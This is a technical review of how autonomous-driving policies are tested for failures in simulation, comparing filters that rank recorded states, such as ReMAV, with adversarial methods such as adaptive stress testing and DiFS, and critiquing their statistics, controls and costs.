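A tester who only wants to search a fixed set of recordings can control the number of tests more simply by sorting the states by score and testing the top 1% or 10%. This sets the number of tests exactly, whatever the distribution of the scores. The conformal guarantee is useful mainly when a threshold set on old recordings has to work on new ones.

Suppose the recordings contain a million segments, each a few seconds long, and each test takes 47 seconds, as in the commercial trucking study. On one simulator, testing the highest-scoring 1% of segments takes about five and a half days, and testing the top 10% takes about 54 days. If the testing budget sets the threshold, only the ranking of the scores matters, so an overconfident discriminator does no harm as long as its overconfidence doesn't change the ranking.

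Sorting requires comparable scores, however. If the tester pooled ReMAV's three scenarios, most of the list would probably come from the straight road and the intersection, because their lowest scores are far below those of the pedestrian crossing. Fixed, equal quotas for each scenario would avoid this but could use a third of the tests on an empty straight road. The tester would do better to start with equal quotas and then move tests to the scenarios that produce failures.

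The list will also contain near-duplicates. A car that hesitates for five seconds at the crossing produces 50 states at ten recordings per second, and an engineer learns little more from testing all 50 than from testing one or two. Keeping only the most suspicious state from each event leaves room on the list for other events.

A budget cut-off always fills the list, even if the policy is nearly perfect, and gives no information about the states below it. Testing a small random sample of these unflagged states provides some information. If 3,000 such tests produce no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate among unflagged states, at 95% confidence. This bound is weak for a mature policy, but the tests would reveal a filter that was missing a common fault.

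### Turning scores into probabilities

If a tester can estimate the chance of failure in each state, the threshold can depend on what a test is worth. Calibration converts a raw score into such an estimate by comparing scores with outcomes. A common form is the logistic curve

p(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + br))),

where r is a score that rises with risk. The tester runs the policy from states with a range of scores, records which runs fail, and chooses a and b to fit the outcomes. A simpler method is to divide the states into groups by score and use the failure rate in each group. In either case, about 1% of the states with an estimate of 1% should fail.

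If finding a failure is worth as much as 500 test runs, the tester should test every state with an estimated chance of failure above 1 in 500. Unlike a two-standard-deviation rule, this threshold flags fewer states as the policy improves, provided the tester recalibrates.

The difficulty is again that failures are rare. The relative error of an estimated failure rate is roughly 1/√m, where m is the number of failures observed, so an error of about 20% requires 25 failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 250,000 runs. Groups where failures are common need fewer runs, but they don't show how risk varies near the bottom of the ranking. Waymo's researchers also left their difficulty scores uncalibrated because failure rates were low.

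A number between 0 and 1 may also be the probability of the wrong event. Even if perfectly calibrated, the output of ReMAV's discriminator would be the probability that a state-action pair came from the recordings, not the probability of a crash. Similarly, SelfOracle's ε is the probability that a normal image exceeds the threshold. It is not the probability that an image above the threshold is harmless, which depends on how common failures are.

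### How rare failures affect the result

Suppose that 1 recorded segment in 10,000 leads to a failure when the policy drives it in simulation, so a million segments contain 100 failures. A filter with the 77% recall and 1% false alarm rate from SelfOracle's introduction would flag 77 of those failures and 9,999 harmless segments. A tester who simulates only the flagged segments would find a failure in about one of every 131, which is about 76 times the rate of random testing, but would miss the other 23 failures.

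The settings that Stocco and colleagues actually measured give very different results at the same hypothetical failure rate:

| Setting and conditions | Segments flagged | Failures flagged | Flagged segments per failure | Gain over random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, normal | 46,072 | 77 | 598 | 17 times |
| 5%, altered | 119,065 | 77 | 1,546 | 6 times |
| 1%, normal | 2,056 | 56 | 37 | about 270 times |
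| 1%, altered | 52,051 | 56 | 931 | 11 times |

Recall in every row is measured under altered conditions, because there were no failures to predict in normal ones. The rows labelled "normal" therefore combine failures from altered conditions with false alarms from normal ones. They resemble a driving log recorded mostly in fine weather, where the crashes happen in storms. If the policy's failures happen in fine weather instead, recall could be far lower.

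The last column follows from a simple relation:

gain = recall / share of segments flagged.

The gain over random testing is at most one divided by the share of states flagged. If the two-standard-deviation rule flags 2.3% of states, the limit is a factor of about 44, reached only if every failure is among them. If it flags 20%, the limit is 5.

Precision from a published experiment can be misleading because it depends on how common failures were in the test. At the 5% setting in altered conditions, 28% of SelfOracle's alarms were correct, but nearly 6% of the windows in that test preceded a failure. If failures occurred in 1 segment in 10,000, the same calculation, with the same recall and false alarm rate, gives a precision below 0.1%. The 60% precision in Grewal and colleagues' tests would also fall if failures were that rare.

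Whether to loosen the threshold depends on how many failures the additional tests would find. In normal conditions, moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting adds about 44,000 tests and 21 failures, or one failure per 2,100 tests. That rate is much lower than one per 37, but still almost five times that of random testing. Loosening the threshold further finds the remaining failures only slowly if the score ranks them among ordinary driving, as it may for a faulty policy on a sunny road.

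## Testing the flagged states

A flagged state must be tested to find out whether it is dangerous. In the third step of ReMAV, Sharif and Marijan run the policy again and add slight noise whenever its score drops below the threshold. They report that noise in a tenth of the states led to three times as many failures as noise in all of them. Other results in the same experiment suggest that the choice of states may not be the reason, which would weaken this evidence for pre-filtering.

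### How the noise is added

Sharif and Marijan don't return to the recorded moments. They run new episodes in the simulator, and the recordings contribute only the reward model and each scenario's threshold. Each step of a test works as follows:

1. The policy receives a camera image and picks a command.
2. The reward model scores the image and command together.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the test program adds noise to the next camera image or to the next actions of the other road users.
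4. The simulator moves on, and the program records any collision or departure from the road.

Suppose the policy coasts towards a pedestrian where it would normally brake, and the score drops to −5, below the pedestrian scenario's threshold of −3.847. The car still coasts, but one step later the test adds noise to the image the policy uses for its next command or to the pedestrian's next movement. The noise stops once the score is back above the threshold.

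The noise in the image follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the noise in other road users' actions is a random number between 0 and 0.001. Both are tiny. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the image noise is typically about a quarter of the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, and if brightness runs from 0 to 255, the noise is a still smaller fraction of that difference. If the pedestrian's action is a walking speed in metres per second, a minute and a half of this noise would shift her position by about 4.5 centimetres.

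Sharif and Marijan keep the noise small because they want to see whether simple disturbances in the right places can replace a trained adversary. This is plausible where a policy favors one command only slightly over another, since a small disturbance could then change its choice. Their example is a policy that is uncertain how far away an object is, so that noise in that part of the image makes it brake too early or too late. But the reward model gives one score for the whole image, which doesn't indicate which part matters, so they add noise to all of it.

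A failure under noise shows that the policy is fragile in that situation, which is useful to an engineer. But it doesn't give the failure probability in normal driving, because the tester has chosen both the noise and the states that receive it. Sharif and Marijan define their failure probability as an average over disturbances, so its value depends on which disturbances they use.

### The experiment and its results

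Sharif and Marijan ran 50 episodes of 1,500 steps for each combination of scenario and noise type. The straight road has no other road users, so they used only image noise there. The five combinations total 250 episodes and 375,000 steps.

The ReMAV paper compares its method with two baselines that use the same noise. One adds noise at randomly chosen steps, which disturbed 49.8% of the states. The other adds noise at every step. The table gives the failure rates, first for image noise and then for noise in other road users' actions.

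| Scenario and failure | No noise | Noise at random steps | Noise at every step | ReMAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road: off-road | 0% | 0% / – | 0% / – | 12.0% / – |
| Pedestrian: hits pedestrian | 0.8% | 5.9% / 13.0% | 6.8% / 20.0% | 32.8% / 48.8% |
| Pedestrian: off-road | 21.4% | 10.0% / 19.0% | 13.8% / 0% | 34.1% / 34.3% |
| Three-way: hits vehicle | 5.4% | 12.9% / 11.1% | 14.5% / 0% | 37.5% / 41.1% |
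| Three-way: hits object | 3.5% | 0% / 1.5% | 0% / 0% | 24.9% / 21.5% |
| Three-way: off-road | 18.9% | 19.2% / 13.3% | 12.3% / 1.0% | 69.8% / 49.8% |

ReMAV also raised collisions with objects in the pedestrian scenario from zero to 16.0% with image noise and to 23.8% with noise in the pedestrian's actions. The car never hit an object on the straight road.

Sharif and Marijan summarise these results as increases of 35% in vehicle collisions, 23% in object collisions, 48% in pedestrian collisions and 50% in departures from the road. These figures are percentage points, and each is the largest rise for any combination of scenario and noise type. Pedestrian collisions, for example, rose from 0.8% to 48.8%, about sixty times the original rate.

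In most episodes the car didn't brake when it met noise in a flagged state. In the pedestrian scenario it often left the road to avoid the pedestrian, and sometimes hit an object by doing so. At the intersection it could still slow down before crossing, but then drove off the road. Leaving the road fits the policy's training, which penalised it far less than collisions. An engineer could act on this finding even if the noise did little to cause the failures.

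Flagging fewer states didn't shorten these tests. ReMAV and both baselines run every episode from the start, so a method that disturbs 9.8% of the steps still simulates all of them. To save simulation time, a tester would have to store the simulator's state shortly before each flagged moment and restart from there.

### What the percentages count

The published rates are more likely shares of steps than of episodes, since a single pedestrian collision in 50 episodes would be 2% and the undisturbed rate is only 0.8%. As a share of steps, 0.8% is 600 of 75,000, which could be many brief contacts or one car stuck against a pedestrian for 600 steps. A method that makes the car stay in a collision longer would then seem to find more failures.

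Sharif and Marijan report an overall average failure rate of 34.3% for ReMAV, 11% for noise at random steps and 11.2% for noise at every step. The 34.3% equals the mean of ReMAV's 13 non-zero results, leaving out its one zero. The same calculation for noise at every step gives 11.4%, close to the reported figure, but leaves out the eight cases where this baseline found no failures. The last two columns below are recalculated from the published results, counting the undisturbed rates once for each noise type.

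| Method | States disturbed | Reported average | Mean of non-zero results | Mean of all 14 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | – | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Noise at random steps | 49.8% | 11% | about 11% | about 8% |
| Noise at every step | 100% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 4.9% |
| ReMAV | 9.8% | 34.3% | 34.3% | 31.9% |

Including the zeros hardly changes ReMAV's lead, but it shows that the car failed less often with noise at every step than with no noise.

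### Why did constant noise find so little?

Adding noise at every step includes the steps that ReMAV would flag. If slight noise in those states makes the policy fail, constant noise should find many of the same failures. It found about a third as many by the reported averages, and Sharif and Marijan don't explain why. They argue that scattered noise is inefficient because the policy isn't equally sensitive everywhere. That is a good reason to expect little from noise at random steps, but constant noise covers every sensitive moment. The rest of this analysis is inferred from their figures and does not appear in their paper.

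One possible explanation is that the earlier noise changes where the car goes. A car that stalls near its starting point never reaches the crossing, hits no one and stays on the road. The distance covered in each run would show whether this happened. But it would be surprising if such small disturbances changed the car's route so much. Constant noise in other road users' actions also still produced pedestrian collisions in 20% of steps, so the car must often have reached the pedestrian.

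Another possibility is that the batches of runs differed in something besides the noise. The off-road rates support this. In the pedestrian scenario, the undisturbed car was off the road 21.4% of the time, but all four baseline tests gave lower rates, and one gave zero. At the intersection, the rate fell from 18.9% to 1.0% with constant noise in the other cars' actions, and collisions fell to zero. Either a barely detectable disturbance made the policy drive much better, or the results vary a lot from one batch to the next.

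The paper's error margins understate this variation. The margin on the 21.4% is only 0.2 percentage points, roughly what results from treating all 75,000 steps as independent observations. But a car that is off the road at one step is very likely to be off it at the next. With 50 independent episodes, the standard error could be as large as 5.8 points. Even with an error that large, the falls from 21.4% to zero and from 18.9% to 1.0% are each more than three standard errors. Ordinary variation between episodes is therefore unlikely to explain them, and a difference that affected whole batches is more plausible.

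One such difference is that ReMAV's test program computes a score at every step, which means running an image network and the discriminator, while the published procedures for the baselines include no scoring. If the simulation kept running during that computation, the policy in ReMAV's runs would have been acting on older images. It would then have braked late or not at all, which is what Sharif and Marijan observed. This is speculation, but it would explain how ReMAV could produce many failures with noise that had almost no effect elsewhere.

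Some collisions in the pedestrian scenario may also have happened before there was any noise to cause them. On average, the first image noise came after about 128 seconds and the first noise in the pedestrian's actions after about 55 seconds. The first pedestrian collision came after 925 steps, which Sharif and Marijan convert to about 55 seconds, so it came no later than the average first noise of either kind. At that pace, an episode of 1,500 steps lasts only 89 seconds, so the average first image noise would come after the episode had ended. Perhaps the steps took longer in those runs, or the clock continued from one episode to the next.

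Tuning may also have widened the gap. Sharif and Marijan say they tried many configurations while training ReMAV and kept the one that performed best, but they don't say how they measured performance. If they measured it by the number of failures found, ReMAV had many chances to get a good result by luck, while the baselines had almost nothing to tune.

Something in ReMAV's runs almost certainly made the car fail more often. Thirteen of its 14 failure rates are above the undisturbed rates, and the largest rise is 51 points, whereas the largest unexplained fall under the baselines is 21. The experiment doesn't show whether the choice of states caused the extra failures, and the weak results from constant noise are a good reason to doubt that it did.

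### Many flags on an easy road

The scenario with the most noise was also not the one with the most failures. The straight road received the most noise, but the car never hit anything there and was off the road 12% of the time. The three-way intersection received the least noise and had the most failures. An engineer who used the number of flags to decide which scenario needed work would start with the straight road.

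Many of the straight-road flags must therefore have been false alarms, meaning that no failure followed even with noise. They came mostly near the start of an episode. Sharif and Marijan plot several of these runs. In some, the car leaves the road at the start or near the end, and in others it drives perfectly throughout. They take the car's recoveries as evidence that the policy is generally sound on this road. That is reasonable, but it means the low scores there had little to do with danger.

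Comparing scenarios doesn't fully test the score, because each scenario has its own threshold. Low-scoring states at the intersection could still be more dangerous than high-scoring states there. Pre-filtering depends on this comparison within a scenario, which the experiment doesn't include because neither baseline adds noise only where the score is high.

A failure can also cause a low score. Once the car has mounted the pavement, the camera shows a view that is rare in the recordings, so the score may drop and trigger more noise. Some of the 9.8% of disturbed states may therefore come after the failures they are supposed to predict.

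### Controls that would settle it

The most informative control, and one of the simplest, is to rerun ReMAV with the noise set to zero and everything else unchanged, including the scoring. If the car still fails about a third of the time, neither the noise nor its placement is responsible. If the failure rate drops to that of undisturbed driving, the scoring computation is not the cause.

A second control is to add the noise to an equal number of high-scoring states, using an upper threshold that selects about 9.8% of steps and keeping everything else the same. Far more failures from the low-scoring states would be direct evidence that the score finds weak spots, while similar numbers from both groups would mean that it adds nothing.

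The random baseline should also add noise to the same share of steps as ReMAV, 9.8% instead of 49.8%. The noise needs similar grouping too, because random choices scatter it over the whole episode, while low scores probably come in runs of consecutive steps. A tester could take the steps ReMAV chose in one episode, such as 400 to 460, and apply noise at those steps in another episode. This keeps the amount and grouping of the noise but removes its connection to the score.

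The tester should repeat all of these tests with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The seeds should vary the traffic, the policy's random choices and the training of the reward model, since a differently trained imitator could flag different states. The tester should then count each batch as one observation when calculating the error margins. At 89 seconds per episode, a batch of 250 episodes takes about six hours. Running ten seeds for each of five conditions (no noise, scoring without noise, low scores, high scores and copied timing) would take about 13 days on one simulator, plus the time to retrain the reward models. That is a reasonable amount of time because the whole case for the method depends on the result.

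The tester should also record when each failure begins, and count it as a success for the method only if noise came shortly before it. Reporting the share of episodes with at least one failure, as well as the share of steps spent in failure, would keep one long collision from dominating the result.

No one appears to have published an independent replication of ReMAV or a later study that uses its scores to choose tests. Researchers have repeated such experiments for other methods. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated and extended an experiment in which reinforcement learning, combined with a search for several kinds of failure at once, had outperformed random search. Sharif and Marijan planned to release their code, which would make it much easier to replicate ReMAV.

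## Cost and failures found, compared with active adversaries

Sharif and Marijan also compare ReMAV with two active adversaries and report that it trains faster, finds more failures and reaches its first failure sooner. Their figures don't support a ranking, because each method attacked a different car in a different way. Better evidence comes from tests on a commercial truck planner, where adversaries found failures in one manoeuvre faster than most filters. A filter's advantage is that it can search many kinds of situation at once.

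### Bayesian optimisation

Some adversaries choose a single disturbance before each run. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on simulated roads to mislead neural networks that drive from camera images. They used Bayesian optimisation to search for damaging patterns. Suppose a few numbers, x, describe a pattern, such as the position and angle of one line. A typical search repeats three steps:

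1. Run the car past a pattern and measure how far it strays from its normal path.
2. Fit a statistical model to all the results so far. For any untried pattern, the model gives a predicted deviation μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x).
3. Choose the next pattern by combining the two, for instance by taking the highest value of μ(x) + 2σ(x).

The model might predict a deviation of 1.0 metre for one pattern, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 0.6 metres for another, with an uncertainty of 0.5. Their values are then 1.2 and 1.6, so the search tries the second pattern because it could turn out much worse for the car.

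The search uses each result to choose the next scenario to test, so it usually needs fewer drives than random testing. It gets harder as x, the list of numbers describing the scenario, gets longer. A few numbers can describe a painted line, but describing a pedestrian who can change speed ten times a second for five seconds takes 50.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing chooses a new disturbance at every step of the run. A reinforcement learning program controls, for example, the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines its aim as finding the most likely trajectory that ends in failure:

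maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

where E is the set of failure states and each a is a disturbance, not an action of the car. The program doesn't need to see inside the simulator. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), it applies a disturbance and receives only the probability of that step and whether the car has failed.

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) gives the reward that turns this aim into a learning problem for the adversary. The reward is log P(a|s) at each step before a failure, 0 when the car fails, and minus infinity if the run ends without a failure. Warner and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a finite one that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles, so the adversary can learn from near misses.

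Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest reward. If sensor errors follow a normal distribution, an error of z standard deviations lowers the log-probability by z²/2. One error of three standard deviations lowers it by 4.5, while three errors of one standard deviation lower it by 1.5 in total. If both sequences would make the car hit the pedestrian, the adversary gets a higher reward for the three small errors, because they are about 20 (e³) times as likely.

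Learning this takes many runs, which is a problem if the simulator is slow. Koren and colleagues therefore find a collision in a simple simulator first and transfer it to a detailed one with a method called the backward algorithm:

1. Run adaptive stress testing in the simple simulator until it finds a collision.
2. Start the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of that collision and train the adversary to cause a failure from there.
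3. After each success, start four steps earlier, and continue back to the beginning of the run.
4. Discard the collision as an artefact of the simple simulator if the starting point has moved back five times in a row without a failure.

The test used a pedestrian crossing and a car that follows a modified version of the textbook driver model from the trucking study. The table gives the number of steps needed to find a first failure. In the last case, the simple simulator left out the filter that smooths the car's measurements of the pedestrian.

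| Simplification | Steps in simple simulator | Detailed steps, new adversary | Detailed steps, adversary reused from simple simulator | Detailed steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No smoothing filter | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |

The method reduces only the number of steps run in the detailed simulator. In the last two cases, the search in the simple simulator alone took more steps than a direct search in the detailed one, so the method reduces total computation only if a simple step takes much less computation than a detailed one.

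### A car trained to cause failures

The adversary can also be another car. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) describe their earlier method, MAD-ARL. They first trained two driving policies, then froze them and used reinforcement learning to train a third car to make them fail. Freezing the policies makes the problem much simpler because the other cars no longer change how they drive, so the adversary can treat them as a fixed part of its surroundings.

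The adversary sees its own camera image and receives the other cars' actions during training, but it cannot access their images or network weights. It learned to leave the road most of the time while crossing an intersection, which gave the other cars an unusual view. Sharif and Marijan trained it against one policy but used it to test two. They then resumed training both policies with the adversary present, and report that this reduced collisions and departures from the road.

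An adversary of this kind can help repair a policy as well as test it. But a failure caused by a car that swerves off the road is useful mainly if real drivers sometimes do something similar. Adaptive stress testing includes likelihood in the reward, whereas how realistically a trained car drives depends on the reward its designers write.

### ReMAV's comparisons with two adversaries

Sharif and Marijan compare ReMAV with Boloor and colleagues' method, which they call BayesOpt, and with Koren and colleagues' stress testing. They appear to have taken the results for both methods from the earlier papers instead of running the methods on their own car.

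| Measure and scenario | ReMAV | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training iterations, straight road | 166 | 400 (BayesOpt) |
| Collisions with objects, three-way intersection | 24.9% in 50 episodes | 2.5% in 600 episodes (BayesOpt) |
| Departures from the road, three-way intersection | 69.8% in 50 episodes | 2.5% in 600 episodes (BayesOpt) |
| Training time, pedestrian crossing | Up to 8 hours | Up to 10 hours (stress testing) |
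| Steps to first collision, pedestrian crossing | 925 | 4,060 (stress testing) |

The 166 iterations are a third of the imitator's 500 training episodes, which covered three scenarios. Adding the straight road's 50 episodes of recording, 20 of scoring and 50 of testing brings ReMAV's total to 286 episodes. BayesOpt has no separate test phase, because each of its 400 iterations is an attempt to make the car fail. ReMAV's total is still lower, but its tests on this road produced no collisions.

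ReMAV's collision rates, which look ten times higher than BayesOpt's, are probably shares of steps, which can't be compared with a count of episodes. If the rates were shares of episodes, ReMAV would have found about 12 collisions and BayesOpt about 15, though ReMAV would have needed far fewer episodes.

The cars also differed before any attack. With no disturbance, ReMAV's car hit objects 3.5% of the time at this intersection and was off the road 18.9% of the time. Both rates are higher than the 2.5% that BayesOpt reached by attacking its own car, so much of the gap may come from the cars or from how each team counted failures. BayesOpt was also not the most efficient attack of its kind. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that a gradient-based search for road patterns needed far fewer drives than Bayesian optimisation in 40 simulated scenarios.

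The step counts for the pedestrian crossing are hard to compare too. Koren and colleagues count every step in the detailed simulator, including those in which the adversary is still learning. If the 4,060 steps are a count of this kind, the equivalent for ReMAV is 925 plus up to 100,000 steps of recording, 333,000 of training the imitator and 40,000 of scoring. The training times favour ReMAV more than the table suggests, because its 8 hours seem to cover all three scenarios, and the paper attributes only about 2.6 of them to the pedestrian crossing. But 10 hours for 4,060 steps would be almost nine seconds per step, which may only mean that Koren and colleagues used a slow simulator.

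Sharif and Marijan also convert the 925 steps to about 55 seconds, but their own table gives 132 seconds to the first collision at the crossing. The 55 seconds matches a different entry in the table, the average time until noise first affected the pedestrian's actions. They state that a test episode takes around 200 seconds, and at that pace 925 steps take 123 seconds.

The longer time changes two conclusions drawn from the 55-second figure. On average, the first collision came more than a minute after the first noise in the pedestrian's actions and a few seconds after the first image noise, so the timing gives no reason to think the collisions came before the noise. A proper replication, with ten repetitions of the five control conditions, would also take about 29 days on one simulator instead of 13.

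Sharif and Marijan concede that the frameworks "cannot be equally compared" because their driving models, inputs, simulation set-ups and measures of success differ. A fair comparison would test every method with the same policy, simulator, permitted disturbances, definition of failure and total simulation time, including training.

### Two adversaries on a commercial planner

Warner and colleagues came closer to this in July by running adaptive stress testing and another adversary on the same truck planner, in the same cut-in manoeuvre and with the same sensor-error model. Random testing had found no collisions in 26 hours.

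The other adversary, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), starts with 500 random sequences of sensor error. It keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together and trains a diffusion model on them, a generator that learns to produce new examples similar to its training data. The model then produces 500 more sequences, and the cycle repeats. These are the results:

| | Adaptive stress testing | DiFS |
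|---|---|---|
| Training, 1,000 episodes | 8.9 hours | 13.0 hours |
| Collision rate in 300 test episodes | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision in the test | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Average log-probability of the sensor errors | −2,870 | −1,491 |

Stress testing produced collisions with less than a twentieth of the computation DiFS needed, but its collisions were much less likely to happen in practice. Part of the gap in log-probability could come from differences in how long the runs lasted. Even so, Warner and colleagues found that the errors in DiFS's collisions were about as likely as ordinary random errors. Stress testing therefore did worse than DiFS at finding the most likely failure, even though that is the formal aim of stress testing. One reason was that the stress-testing adversary had learned to push the other car's perceived position to the right before the collision, although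 only the push to the left mattered.

Stress testing also kept finding much the same failure, a problem called mode collapse. This happens because an adversary rewarded for each success can receive as much reward by repeating one collision as by finding new ones. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) had already reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to repeat the same types of failure and to find failures the car could not have avoided. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures.

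The 284 collisions from stress testing therefore represent far fewer than 284 distinct failures. Warner and colleagues summarised them with principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, and found three groups. The typical error sequence from each group caused collisions again when they applied it to the same and similar scenarios, so an engineer could start with three patterns instead of hundreds of recordings.

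DiFS caused nine collisions in the test. Warner and colleagues class four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², its physical limit. The other five are planner failures, which cost about $0.93 each to find. But a planner that reacted earlier might have avoided some of the four, because the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before the collision on average.

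All of these failures also depend on the assumed sensor errors. The standard deviation of the error in the direction of travel is one metre plus 2% of the distance, or two metres for a car 50 metres ahead. Warner and colleagues intend this as an upper limit for a sensor that meets its specification. A collision under these errors reveals a weakness in the planner, but it doesn't show that the truck would crash with its actual sensors.

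### The full cost of each route

Published comparisons tend to report only the training time or the number of tests. The next table lists the stages for ReMAV and for stress testing on the truck. The hours for ReMAV's scoring and the truck's trial settings are estimates based on the pace of recording and of the main training run.

| Stage | ReMAV, three scenarios | Stress testing, one truck manoeuvre |
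|---|---|---|
| Recording | 150 episodes, 4 hours | None |
| Training | 500 episodes, up to 8 hours | 1,000 episodes, 8.9 hours |
| Finding the threshold or settings | 60 episodes, about 1.6 hours | 15 configurations of 300 episodes, about 40 hours |
| Testing | 250 episodes, about 14 hours | 300 episodes, 5.5 hours |

The two columns come from different simulators and planners, so their totals don't show which method uses fewer resources. They do show that training is a small part of the total. For the truck, the search for good settings took more episodes than training and testing combined. The search was necessary because the collision rate fell from 96% to 3% when the learning rate was 0.001 or 0.00005 instead of 0.0003. Sharif and Marijan also tried many configurations of ReMAV but don't report the resources these took.

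ReMAV's training saved little time at the pedestrian crossing. Noise at random steps, which needs no training, led to a first collision after 181 seconds, 48 seconds later than ReMAV. At the three-way intersection, ReMAV took 47 seconds and random noise took 45 minutes. If each later collision there took as long to find as the first, the time saved would exceed the 2.6 hours of training for that scenario after four collisions.

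For a mature policy, the time needed to find each further failure matters more. Suppose 1 recorded segment in 10,000 leads to a failure, and each test takes 47 seconds. A filter that makes failures 50 times as common among the tested segments would find one every 200 tests, or 2.6 hours. On the truck planner, DiFS needed 16.8 hours of training and testing to find 33 collisions, about one every 31 minutes. To match that rate, the filter would have to make failures about 256 times as common, which is possible only if it flags less than 0.4% of the segments.

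This calculation favours the adversary in one respect, because DiFS chose harmful sensor errors while the filter depends on failures occurring under ordinary ones. But DiFS spent its 16.8 hours on a single manoeuvre. Doing the same for 100 kinds of situation would take 70 days on one simulator, whereas a filter can rank all 100 together. ReMAV's imitator would have to practise in each of them, so its training would take longer too, but a predictor like the one Uesato and colleagues trained in five minutes from old failures needs no such practice.

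With either method, a tester then has to confirm the failures by rerunning each collision, checking whether the car could have avoided it, repeating it in a more detailed simulator if there is one, and removing duplicates. The computing is cheap. At the $1.20 per hour that Warner and colleagues give, training and testing the stress-testing adversary cost about $17. The engineers who prepare the tests and study the collisions probably cost far more, so a method that finds five different failures can be cheaper overall than one that finds the same failure 284 times.

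The tester has to repeat much of this work each time the policy is updated. ReMAV's reward model measures how closely driving matches the old version's typical behavior, so the tester needs new recordings and a new reward model, or at least evidence that the old ranking still works. An adversary has likewise learned the old version's weaknesses.

Some evidence suggests that adversaries can be reused. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in five metres closer or farther away, their trained adversary still caused a collision in every episode. Koren and colleagues needed up to 85% fewer detailed simulation steps when they reused the adversary from the simple simulator. The adversarial car in MAD-ARL worked against a policy it had not trained on. A developer would need an adversary to work on later versions of the same mature planner, which none of these experiments tested.

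### Cars that react and opponents that respond

An adversary can create situations that nobody recorded. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (March 2026) describes ADV-0, which takes a recorded traffic scene and gives another vehicle a more dangerous path. The new path is meant to lower the driving policy's total reward, which includes progress and staying on the road, so ADV-0 also finds failures without a collision, such as a car that stalls at an intersection or strays from its route.

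The paper's collision rates show how much depends on whether the tested car can react:

| Path of the other vehicle | Car repeats its recorded path | Textbook driver model | Policy trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | – | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| Chosen by ADV-0 | 91.1% | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| Chosen by a heuristic attack | 100% | 74.7% | 69.6% |

ADV-0 caused a collision in 91% of scenes when the car repeated its recorded path, but in fewer than half when the car could brake or steer away. An adversary or filter that checks for danger only against the car's recorded path will therefore count many collisions that a reacting car would avoid.

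The paper states that ADV-0 outperforms competing methods, but the heuristic attack caused more collisions against all three cars. A high collision rate isn't necessarily a good result, because an attacker can always cause collisions by driving straight into the car. The tested policies were also far from mature, colliding in more than a sixth of scenes with ordinary recorded traffic.

ADV-0 controls the variety of its attacks with a temperature, τ. It chooses candidate path k with probability proportional to exp(−J_k/τ), where J_k is the driving policy's expected reward. If two paths differ by 0.1 in expected reward, the path with the lower reward is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at τ = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at τ = 0.01. A temperature of 0.1 gave the best results. Values near zero led to the same few worst cases, while at τ = 5 the choice was almost uniformly random and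 the attacks were too weak.

ADV-0 picks the other vehicle's path before the run starts, so that vehicle doesn't respond to what the tested car does. Some failures happen only when another road user reacts to the car. For example, a pedestrian might step back whenever the car moves off and step forward whenever it stops, until the policy drives on without waiting. An adversary that acts at every step, as in adaptive stress testing or MAD-ARL, can learn this behavior. ReMAV can't, because it only adds tiny random changes to what other road users already do.

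It is easier to estimate how likely a failure is when it is found from recorded driving than when an adversary finds it. The car has already been in each flagged state, at least in the simulator, and one can count in the logs how often it meets similar ones. Estimating the likelihood of an adversary's failure requires assuming a model of sensor errors or traffic. If the adversary causes the failure with a pattern of black lines on the road, there may be no sensible way to estimate its likelihood.

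### Combining a filter with an adversary

ADV-0 already uses a form of pre-filtering. Running the policy against every candidate path would take too long, so ADV-0 compares each candidate with paths the policy has recently driven and estimates the reward from simple geometry. It then simulates only the chosen attack.

In a check against 12,800 full simulations, the estimates put two candidates in the right order 80% of the time, and their top four included the most damaging candidate 84% of the time. The policy's average reward was 29.9 under attacks chosen using the estimates, compared with 27.6 under attacks chosen using full simulation. Choosing by estimate therefore kept most of the attack's strength with far less computation. The estimates can still be wrong where the policy would respond to an attack by driving in a way it hasn't before.

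Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, go further and use a failure predictor to decide where the adversary should attack. Their June preprint presents AlignADV, a method for training a policy, which works as follows:

1. Take 20 states that an earlier version of the policy met in a scenario, including the most dangerous ones.
2. Record what the current policy would do in those states, and how good its actions look to its own value function and to those of two expert policies.
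3. Add a "behavioural fingerprint", the current policy's actions in 149 fixed situations.
4. Predict the chance that the policy will complete the scenario safely, without running it.
5. Choose scenarios with a probability proportional to the predicted chance of failure, and let an adversary change another vehicle's path in some of them.

Mei and colleagues can recompute the fingerprint for each new version of the policy without new driving, which addresses the problem of updates. But the predictor requires the policy and its value function, so recordings alone aren't enough.

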